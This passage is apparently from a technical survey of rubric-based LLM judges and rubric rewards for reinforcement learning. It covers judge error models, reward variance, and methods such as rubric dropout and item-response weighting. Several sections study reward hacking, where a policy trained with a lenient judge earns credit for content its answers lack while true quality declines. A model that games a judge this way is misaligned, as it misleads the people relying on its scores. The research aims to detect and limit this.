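Overlapping criteria count the same fact more than once. Suppose the lawyer already asks whether the memo names the 1998 Act and then adds "bases its advice on the correct legislation". One judge treats the new criterion as a repetition and passes a memo that names the Act. Another reads it as requiring more, looks for section numbers and fails the same memo for omitting them. Even when the judges agree, a memo that cites the wrong statute loses credit twice for one mistake.

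Conflicting criteria force the judge to set priorities. A rubric might ask the memo to "advise clearly whether to sue" and also to "make no recommendation until the client confirms the payment dates". No memo can do both. A judge that sees both criteria together may decide that one matters more and relax the other, and a second judge may choose differently. If the judge sees each criterion separately, its verdicts will be consistent, but every memo will pass one criterion and fail the other, so with equal weights the pair can't distinguish any two attempts.

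Such contradictions can easily arise when a developer merges rubrics written by several people. In one RubricBench task, the user asks for a Java program that converts database queries from one language to another in all cases. The experts' rubric requires the answer to admit that this is impossible and define a limited scope, while a model's rubric requires a complete solution built with particular software libraries. To prevent conflicts within the experts' rubrics, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators work independently and a senior reviewer keep the criteria they agreed on. The rubrics were then checked for contradictions and overlaps.

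Even carefully written rubrics didn't stop judges from setting their own priorities. One rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met more criteria. In another case, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie with a point about healthy hydration that was not in the rubric. Separate verdicts on each criterion, combined using fixed weights, would have taken these decisions away from the judge, although the weights would have to be right.

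#### Splitting and filtering together

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use one procedure to address both coarse and overlapping criteria. A language model drafts criteria after reading the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another discards criteria that largely repeat an existing one. The process stops after the filters have rejected 15 proposals, and by then the average rubric has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The method then gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated.

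Their analysis shows why this last step matters. It sets an upper limit on the chance that the summed verdicts favour the wrong answer. In the simplest case, *m* criteria are equally informative, have equal weights and have errors with the same correlation *ρ* between any two of them. The formula then gives the same limit as for a smaller number of independent criteria:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

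If the correlation between criteria is 0.3, five criteria provide as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 3.0. An endless list would provide only as much as about 3.3. Adding criteria that overlap therefore brings little new information, but the judge still has to give a verdict on each one.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two collections of answer pairs, JudgeBench and PPE. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer.

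| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after reading sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

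Shen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's score fell 13 points, from 55.6% to 42.9% in the first column, when it used naive rubrics, which it wrote without seeing any answers. When it wrote criteria after reading sample answers, its score on the same benchmark rose to 66.8%, although its scores in the other three columns fell slightly. The result shows that poor criteria can be worse than none, but it is little evidence about overload, because the naive rubrics may have covered the wrong things.

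Splitting and filtering then improved every column by 2.3 to 6.5 points, and the adjusted weights added another 2.5 to 3.7. The PPE figures come from about 10,200 pairs, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of finer criteria from that of discarding bad ones.

Running the cycle for longer may have overloaded the rubric. When the researchers stopped after 20 rejected proposals instead of 15, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with adjusted weights. The formula would predict this difference if the extra criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. However, the evidence is weak, because the larger drop is only 13 of 350 pairs and accuracy also dipped when the threshold rose from 5 to 10.

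The researchers also used these rubrics as rewards. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by as much as 160% during training, compared with 10–20% under simpler rubrics. These percentages are hard to compare because the reward in each run apparently came from its own rubric. The trained models' scores on outside benchmarks are better evidence, and they were also higher with the full method. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, the Qwen model gained 5.5 points for accuracy and 12.5 for completeness.

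### Lists that are too long

Even clear, compatible criteria can overload the judge if there are too many. If the lawyer's rubric has 30 criteria and the judge handles them all in one pass, it may search the memo carefully for some and rely on a general impression for others. A second judge may search carefully for different ones.

The verdicts can also influence one another, because a language model writes them in sequence and reads the earlier ones when producing the next. If it mistakenly decides that the memo cites the wrong statute, it may also mark down the memo's application of the law to each contract. Rao and Callison-Burch call this mixing of separate questions "criterion conflation" and group it with the halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgments of particular qualities.

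Spillover makes the total score less stable even if each verdict is as accurate as before. Suppose a judge gets each of 30 equally weighted verdicts wrong 10% of the time, so it makes three mistakes on average. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation of their number is about 1.6. If any two mistakes have a correlation of 0.2, it is about 4.3, so the judge may make almost no mistakes on one reading of a memo and seven or eight on the next.

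#### Does accuracy fall as the list grows?

RubricBench comes close to testing the effect of rubric length, but the quality of the criteria mattered far more in its results. When Zhang and colleagues gave judges random subsets of the experts' criteria, going from two criteria to eight raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3% and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.5% to 72.7%. Sampling 32 model-generated rubrics instead of 4 lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8% and left Gemini-3-Flash's at about 57%. Both judges were therefore much more accurate with two expert criteria than with either number of generated rubrics.

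The generated lists were often long and off target. The OpenRubric method produced an average of 15.4 criteria per task, 73% of which matched nothing in the experts' rubric, and its lists still left out more than half of the experts' criteria. Some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable, since a language model did the matching under strict rules and agreed with a human check 79% of the time. Human graders also struggled with generated rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose the right answer 92% of the time with the experts' criteria and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini chose the right answer 83% of the time with the experts' criteria and 54% with its own. The judge's limited ability to follow a list explains only a small part of these failures.

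None of these experiments varies the number of criteria alone. Removing an expert's criterion shortens the list but also removes something that matters, and generating more criteria changes their average quality. The method of Shen and colleagues obtains a separate verdict on each criterion, so its results don't show what happens when one prompt contains 20 criteria. A cleaner test would take one criterion with a known correct verdict and ask the judge about it alone, then with 4, 14 and 29 other valid criteria in the same prompt. Any change in accuracy on that criterion would be due to the added criteria.

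### One call for the whole rubric or one for each criterion

A developer can avoid some of this strain by having the judge assess each criterion in a separate call, as Autorubric does by default. Each call leaves out the judge's other verdicts, so one mistake can't lead directly to the next. *MARCA* (2026), a benchmark of web search in English and Portuguese, instead puts the question, the answer and the complete checklist in one prompt, which costs less. GPT-4.1 then gives a yes-or-no decision and a short explanation for each item.

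For a group of 16 attempts and a rubric of 30 criteria, judging each criterion in a separate call takes 480 calls per task instead of 16. Each call has to include the attempt again, so with transcripts of almost 50,000 tokens, like the coding sessions in RuVerBench, judging would use almost 24 million input tokens per task instead of 0.8 million. A panel of three judges would triple both figures.

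Prompt caching reduces the difference. The provider stores its processing of the text the calls share and charges less when a later call reuses it. If reused text cost a tenth of the normal price, reading each transcript 30 times would cost about four times as much as reading it once, instead of 30 times. Autorubric supports caching for this reason and runs the calls in parallel to save time. The choice of judge can matter as much to the budget as the number of calls. On one benchmark, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash ranked three research systems in the same order as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cost five to six times less.

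The evidence that separate calls improve accuracy is weaker than their popularity suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch justify their default by citing CheckEval and another checklist method, RocketEval. *RubricRAG* (2026) notes only that handling all the criteria at once may need a larger model. The most direct evidence is the RuVerBench result that combined calls hurt accuracy mainly on coding transcripts. If that holds elsewhere, separate calls are most valuable for long transcripts, where they also cost most. For a one-page memo, a developer may lose little accuracy by judging criteria together.

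Grading each criterion in a separate call doesn't make verdicts on a vague criterion consistent. In a test of Autorubric on 65 research questions with rubrics written by AI researchers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash separately graded each of 931 criteria for three systems. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis and 14–15% of those about depth or listing items. Short answers don't guarantee accuracy either. On students' chemistry answers of about 120 words, with six to eight criteria per question, Gemini-3-Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts. Showing it five graded examples raised that to 80.7%.

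But a judge that scores each criterion in isolation can't see how the criteria fit together. "Applies it correctly to both contracts" makes no sense without the criterion that names the statute, so the lawyer has to write each criterion to stand alone. A judge that sees the whole rubric can also recognize when a memo meets many small criteria but still gives bad advice. This may be one reason why Gunjal and colleagues' models learned most from a single rating based on the whole rubric, even though that method gives the judge the most freedom to decide how much each criterion matters.

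Developers can also compromise by judging criteria in small batches. Six batches of five would take 96 calls per task, and related criteria could go in different batches to limit spillover. Another way to save calls is to judge only the criteria on which the attempts are most likely to differ.

### Can a stronger judge use coarser criteria?

Shan and Shao draw on EvoLM to suggest that small judges may need precise criteria while larger judges tolerate coarser ones, but EvoLM's results give little support to the claim about larger judges. If stronger judges could fill in what a coarse criterion leaves out, developers could write shorter rubrics as judges improve.

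Li and colleagues compared rubrics that Qwen3-8B wrote before and after it was trained to write rubrics. After training, the share of criteria that were only labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that stated an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One mathematics rubric put 80% of its weight on a criterion that gave the answer, 144. Several judges then used both sets of rubrics on RewardBench 2, a test of whether a judge ranks the better answer first.

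| Judge | With the earlier rubrics | With the more specific rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5% | 43.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% |

With more specific rubrics, the larger Qwen judge gained 22.7 points and the smaller one gained 19.8. If the larger judge were less affected by coarse criteria, it should have gained less. The smaller judge also did better with the specific rubrics than the larger one did with the earlier rubrics. However, these are all small models by current standards, and the trained rubrics may have improved in ways other than becoming more specific.

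The judges from other model families gained far less, and Mistral-7B did slightly worse, which suggests that the rubrics were partly suited to the judge used in training. Li and colleagues therefore trained rubric writers with five small judges at once, and in some versions rewarded rubrics when the judges using them agreed on which answer was better. One such version raised the JudgeBench score of OLMo-3-7B, which was not among the five, from 40.2% to 46.2%, but another, in which agreement played a smaller role, lowered it to 31.1%. Rewarding agreement can therefore help a rubric work with a new judge, but not reliably.

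Li and colleagues also varied the size of the judge during training, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The resulting policies averaged between 66.5% and 69.3% across twelve benchmarks, with no steady trend. Each rubric writer had adapted to its own judge, so the experiment did not test whether a larger judge could handle rubrics that were too coarse for a smaller one.

RubricBench extends the comparison to more capable models. The table shows how often each judge chose the answer that people preferred.

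| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Rubric experts wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Stronger judges do better without a rubric, so they can supply some of the missing standards themselves. But the experts' criteria still added about 22 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 for GPT-5.1, compared with 27 for GPT-4o-mini. The judges' own rubrics differed from the experts' in content as well as granularity, so these gains don't measure only how well the judges handle coarse criteria.

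There is better evidence for the reverse claim, that precise criteria let a weaker judge handle more of the grading. In EvoLM, a small judge could check for the number 144 without deriving it, and well-informed criteria similarly helped the lightweight judge in Agentic Rubrics. A stronger judge may give better verdicts with the same rubric, but so far there is little evidence that developers who use one should merge the rubric's criteria.

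## What do judge errors do to training, and when do more criteria stop helping?

Training compares the attempts in a group, so one wrong verdict changes the advantages of all of them. The four lease memos have rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5. If the judge wrongly decides that memo C states the notice period, memo C's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and the group mean rises to 0.575.

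| | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C | Memo D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with correct verdicts | 1.57 | 0 | −0.39 | −1.18 |
| Advantage after the mistake about memo C | 1.26 | −0.29 | 0.48 | −1.45 |

Training now makes memo C more likely even though C omits the notice period. It also makes memo B less likely, although the judge's verdicts on B haven't changed. The lasting harm depends on whether the judge consistently makes the same mistake on memos like C.

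### Errors that average out and errors that accumulate

Suppose the judge passes an unmet criterion with probability *a* and fails a met one with probability *b*. If an attempt meets the criterion with probability *p*, the judge says yes with probability

$$P(\text{yes}) = a + (1 - a - b)\,p$$

Judge errors multiply the expected gap between a better and a worse attempt by 1 − *a* − *b*, so the better attempt still scores higher on average as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1. If both equal *e*, the factor is 1 − 2*e*, and a 10% error rate leaves 80% of the true gap on average. A random mistake may favour memo C in one group and a better memo in the next. These mistakes partly cancel over many groups, and their main effect is that the policy needs more attempts to learn the same thing.

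The cancellation depends on *a* and *b* being the same for every attempt, but a systematic error varies with what the attempt contains. If the judge passes the notice criterion whenever a memo discusses notice in general terms, every such memo earns the points, and training makes them more common. Training on more groups only reinforces the error. This can happen without the policy having any information about the judge, because each update favours whatever scored well. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises without the policy doing the task better.

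Repeating the judging reveals only random errors. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three independent verdicts on each combination of response and criterion. On average, 1.27% of verdicts differed from the consensus, or about one verdict for every four responses graded on a 20-criterion rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, however, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that their two training judges disagreed with the majority of a stronger panel on 7.9–24.2% of criteria. The studies used different judges and responses, but the gap suggests that a judge would repeat most of its mistakes if it graded the same response again.

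### Why noise matters most when attempts are nearly equal

Random errors are more harmful when the attempts in a group barely differ, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the true share of criteria met. With *K* equally weighted criteria and independent errors, the fraction of the variance in rewards that comes from the judge's mistakes is

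$$\text{noise share} = \frac{e(1-e)/K}{(1-2e)^2\sigma^2 + e(1-e)/K}$$

With 20 criteria and a judge error rate of 10%, mistakes account for 15% of the variance in scores if the number of criteria actually met has a standard deviation of four across the group, and 92% if the standard deviation is half a criterion. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives the advantages in both groups the same spread, so the policy is updated just as strongly by the second group, where mistakes decided most of the order. If the developer only subtracts the mean, as GLM-5 does for agent tasks, the advantages in the second group are about 40% as large as those in the first.

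Judge errors can give equally good attempts different rewards, which training then treats as a signal. A group of eight equally good attempts should all get the same reward and cause no update. With a 10% error rate, 57% of such groups get differing rewards when there is one criterion, and over 99.9% do when there are 20. The usual measure of reward density is the share of groups with differing rewards, so it can rise because the judge has become less reliable.

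### A simple model of the trade-off

More criteria give more evidence about which of two attempts is better, but a longer rubric may also cause the judge to make more mistakes. A simple model with invented error rates shows how these effects can balance.

Suppose the better attempt is more likely to meet each criterion by an amount *d*. After *K* verdicts on each attempt, the expected gap in the number of criteria credited is *K*(1 − 2*e*)*d*. If the chance of a yes is near one half, each verdict has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the gap between the two totals has a standard deviation of about √(*K*/2). Dividing the expected gap by this random variation gives

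$$\text{separation} = \frac{K(1-2e)\,d}{\sqrt{K/2}} = \sqrt{2}\,d\,(1-2e)\sqrt{K}$$

The power to tell the attempts apart therefore grows in proportion to (1 − 2*e*)√*K*. If the noise in any two verdicts on an attempt has correlation *ρ*, *K* becomes *K*/(1 + *ρ*(*K* − 1)), the same adjustment that Shen and colleagues derived for overlapping criteria. The table also gives the approximate chance that the better attempt scores higher when it meets each criterion 60% of the time and the worse one does so 40% of the time.

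| Criteria | Invented error rate | Power, independent noise | Better attempt scores higher | Power, correlation of 0.2 | Better attempt scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2.0 | 72% | 1.5 | 66% |
| 20 | 10% | 3.6 | 84% | 1.6 | 68% |
| 40 | 25% | 3.2 | 81% | 1.1 | 62% |

With independent noise, going from 20 to 40 criteria helps as long as the judge's error rate, initially 10%, stays below about 22%. With a correlation of 0.2, a rise to just under 12% cancels the benefit. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how much new evidence the added criteria provide, even if the judge handles a long list well.

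Yazdani and colleagues provide some theoretical support for the square root. They prove that if verdicts are independent once an attempt's quality is known, the information in a rubric is the sum of the information in its criteria. That sum is an upper limit on the squared signal-to-noise ratio of any single score computed from the verdicts. With *K* equally informative criteria, the best possible ratio therefore grows with √*K*.

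The model also assumes that all criteria have equal weight and are equally informative, and that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, whatever the attempt contains. It counts chance differences in which criteria an attempt meets as noise. For two finished memos, only the judge's mistakes are random, and the power then falls by 39% instead of 12% between 20 and 40 criteria. The model leaves out systematic errors, so it is probably too favourable to long rubrics.

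Fitting this model to real data would require expert verdicts on the same attempts under rubrics of several lengths, to show how the error rate changes with length. Comparing the errors on different criteria for the same attempt would give the correlation between them. A developer would also need to measure *d* separately for the added criteria, since rubric authors are likely to write down the most important differences first.

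### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

A reward can rank every pair of attempts correctly and still be a poor teacher if their rewards barely differ. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study *reward variance*, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the mean reward for the policy's answers to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to

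$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the initial policy. An eightfold reduction in variance doubles this minimum time. Accuracy does not enter the formula, because it depends only on the order of the rewards and not on the distance between them. A perfectly accurate reward can therefore teach arbitrarily slowly, while a reward that ranks most answers wrongly can teach quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest.

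Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with different rewards on a common scale. They used a high-quality reward model as a proxy for true quality. They also made a version of it that kept every ranking but reduced the differences between scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward with the highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
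| Learned reward with the lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward worked better than the true reward. Variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards.

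The theory assumes exact updates, but real training estimates them from samples. Some proofs also assume that each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could restore much of the lost speed if the judge's verdicts are right, but it also enlarges the errors if the judge is unreliable.

Finer criteria usually increase variance, and the results support them mainly for short runs. Razin and colleagues found that when training with a learned reward went on long enough, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. A detailed rubric with an error-prone judge might therefore help for the first few hundred steps and do harm later.

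### What a policy learns from a lenient judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same policy with a weak judge and a strong one. They compared several candidate judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives errors as a share of all verdicts.

| Judge | Medical: false passes | Medical: false fails | Science: false passes | Science: false fails |
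|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's total error rate in science is 24%, close to the highest hypothetical rate in the trade-off model, but most of its errors are false passes. A false fail takes credit away from a good answer, whereas a false pass gives the policy a reward it can earn repeatedly for work its answers don't contain.

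The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the policy had just started to get credit for and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The rise in medicine with the weak judge was almost the same for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

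The share of rejected new credits can rise without reward hacking. If the policy stops making real progress while the judge keeps making random mistakes, those mistakes will make up a growing share of the new credits. The total scores are better evidence of reward hacking. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The weak-judge policy's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its earlier gain. The strong-judge policy ended at about 0.316, close to its peak.

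The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of medical answers with expert labels, its members scored 79.7–80.9 on F1 averaged over passes and fails, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits the strong judge gave. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, only about four points lower, yet training with the two judges gave very different results. A modest gap on a fixed set of answers can matter much more once a policy learns to produce answers that the judge wrongly credits. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

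Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge credited it when the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response only implied it or left it out, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or concept instead of the one required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in similar proportions. Splitting criteria that have several parts could reduce the first type, but it wouldn't prevent the other two.

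#### Credit without the required content

*MetaRubric* directly tests whether credit depends on what a response contains. The researchers had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. One version removed the information or action that the criterion required but kept the general statements. The other kept the required content and removed the general statements. The researchers then judged the edited versions.

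| Judge | Credit remaining without the required content | Credit remaining without general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini was only 11 percentage points less likely to give credit when the required content was removed than when irrelevant content was removed, and GPT-5.4-mini was 25 points less likely. These differences correspond roughly to 1 − *a* − *b* in the formula for random errors, so the errors remove most of the difference in credit between a correct response and an empty one. These results are probably worse than they would be for a random sample of attempts, because all these attempts had already received credit and some may never have deserved it.

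MetaRubric's response is to give every criterion three scores between 0 and 1 and count only the lowest:

$$\text{credit} = \min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

Coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether evidence backs it. A response that gives the wrong sample size can score well on coverage but lose credit on satisfaction. Removing these checks, along with a related limit on the whole response, lowered the score by 1.22 points on the difficult part of HealthBench and by 2.59 points on a dental imaging test. This result moderately supports asking about evidence separately.

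The headline gains are weaker evidence of what the checks contribute. On PubMedQA, which can be scored without a judge, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it beat the best of three other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Those algorithms didn't use MetaRubric's adaptive rubrics or evidence checks. Each result comes from one run. The same judge model still supplies all three scores, so it can make the same mistake in each.

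### When the verdicts are right but the rubric is incomplete

A better judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge for medical training, then had a panel of models compare the trained policy with the original. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

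The content of the rubrics may explain the decline. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, and less than 9% was on criteria that check correctness or penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers didn't train a policy on a differently balanced rubric, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline.

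*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar finding, in which a policy covered more medical criteria but gave less appropriate advice. The finding also means that adding criteria can stop helping even if the judge checks them perfectly, because each extra fact to mention gives the policy another reason to write more. Penalising a common false claim could help more than rewarding another fact, but Li and colleagues' HealthBench scores fell when they added pitfalls that their judge couldn't assess accurately.

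### Rewarding a changing subset of the criteria

Changing which criteria count during training can make systematic errors harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random selection of 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. It uses the same remaining criteria for every attempt in a group, so the rewards stay comparable.

Suppose a memo is four points ahead of its group's average, and each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being removed. If one criterion accounts for the whole lead, the memo loses that lead half the time. If four criteria contribute one point each, it loses the whole lead only one time in 16. The average lead before normalisation is two points in both cases, but the reward is more reliable for the memo that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition for why the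 method works and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, evaluated them on HealthBench's difficult subset and on ResearchQA. In the ordinary medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, after which Claude's score fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. The table gives Claude's scores.

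| Criteria removed at each step | Medical: peak | Medical: average over steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduces the later decline more than it improves the peak. With half of the criteria removed, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points in the ordinary run. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better science model than continuing to step 600 with dropout, but a developer would need to check the policy with a stronger judge to know when to stop. The late gains from dropout were smaller in medicine than in science, and removing half of the medical criteria made no difference to the smallest policy's average. In a separate medical comparison, removing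 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of random removal. If three criteria check for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tested grouping criteria with similar wording and removing each group together. This raised the stronger judge's score further in both subjects and at every model size.

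The judge still grades the complete rubric, so dropout doesn't reduce the amount of judging. But the results are some evidence about how many criteria a reward needs at one time. In the trade-off model, cutting 30 criteria to 15 reduces the power to separate attempts by 29% if the noise is independent, but by only 5% if its correlation is 0.2. The peaks barely changed, which fits the correlated case better, but this isn't a direct test because the policy is still scored on the other criteria at later steps.

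### Weighting criteria by the information they provide

Yazdani and colleagues try to get more information from the verdicts with a method they call Rubric Response Theory. It borrows from the theory of school tests, which describes each question by its difficulty and by how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students. The chance that attempt *i* meets criterion *j* is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

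where *z* is the attempt's overall quality, *b* is the criterion's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates attempts. Φ is the standard normal curve that converts any number into a probability. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and criterion, and training updates these predictions from new verdicts. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains an attempt's whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior assumption about how quality varies. Two attempts that meet the same number of criteria can therefore receive different rewards.

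The method can also choose which criteria to judge. After each set of verdicts, it picks the criterion expected to give the most information about the current attempts. In the researchers' data, 52–81% of criteria got the same verdict on every attempt in a group, so there was room to judge fewer criteria. The table shows the average share of criteria that the trained Qwen3.5-4B policies met on four datasets. Some rows are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

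| Reward | Criteria judged in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weighted sum | All | 73.4 |
| Usual weighted sum | Random half | 71.1 |
| New method, fixed predictions | All | 74.6 |
| New method, fixed predictions | Random half | 73.0 |
| New method, fixed predictions | Half chosen for information | within 0.1 of 73.4 |
| New method, updated predictions | All | 75.1 |

Judging a carefully chosen half of the criteria gave about the same score as judging all of them with the usual reward. It also cut the total time per training step by 24–29% on the two datasets where the researchers measured it. The gain from the new reward itself is less certain. It was 1.7 points for this policy, but −0.2 and +0.1 for two others, with one training run for each.

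The random-half comparison is one of the few direct tests of how the number of verdicts in a reward affects training. With the usual weighted sum, using all the criteria instead of half added 2.3 points. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, removed half of the criteria at each step without lowering the peak score. The results possibly differ because Yazdani and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a much stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, so the additional verdicts were more reliable. But the two experiments also used different policies, rubrics and tests, so the judge may not explain the difference.

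#### When informative criteria are the exploitable ones

A criterion can separate attempts well because the judge makes a systematic mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts a vague phrase that appears in half of the attempts, those attempts will get a different verdict from the rest. A method that favors criteria with varied verdicts may then give that criterion more influence.

POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which attempts differ. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.9 points above the usual reward. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, where a weak judge supplied the reward and a stronger one measured the result, it scored 27.0, against 28.2 for the usual reward. It also had the largest share of criteria that the weak judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weighting may have concentrated training on the criteria the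 policy was learning to exploit. Rubric Response Theory is more elaborate, but it also learns from the judge's verdicts, so it could have the same problem, and higher scores on rubric criteria can't rule that out.

Yazdani and colleagues tested their method by corrupting verdicts and comparing the resulting advantages with those from clean scores. When the errors affected only some criteria, the method preserved the clean advantages better than a simple count did, by 1.3 to 5.1 points of similarity. When the errors affected all criteria equally, or the judge was more lenient toward longer responses, the simple count did better by 0.8 to 1.2 points. The method can therefore reduce the influence of some unreliable criteria, but it is poorly suited to correcting a judge's general bias.

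The assumption that verdicts are independent is only partly correct. Estimated quality explained 73–85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and the remaining dependence was greatest among criteria with similar wording. Weights based on information can therefore count nearly the same evidence twice.

### Which added criteria help late in training

As the policy improves, criteria that once separated weak attempts from good ones start to get the same verdict on all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best responses do most damage. In the ideal solution to a common training objective, the new policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to

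$$e^{r/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *β* is 0.2, a response with reward 1 gets about 12 times the weight of one with reward 0.5. Giving a mediocre response the top reward therefore matters far more than misranking two poor responses. In their calculations, a reward that ranked the top 10% correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate amounts of training, even if it misranked the rest.

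Ordinary rubrics were least accurate in this part of the scale. When GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from prompts alone, they identified the better response in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties count as mistakes, so 40.3% doesn't mean the rubrics usually preferred the worse response. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of strong responses and had it refine the rubric to capture the differences. After four pairs, accuracy on the stronger model's responses rose to 47.9–49.2%, depending on how varied the examples were.

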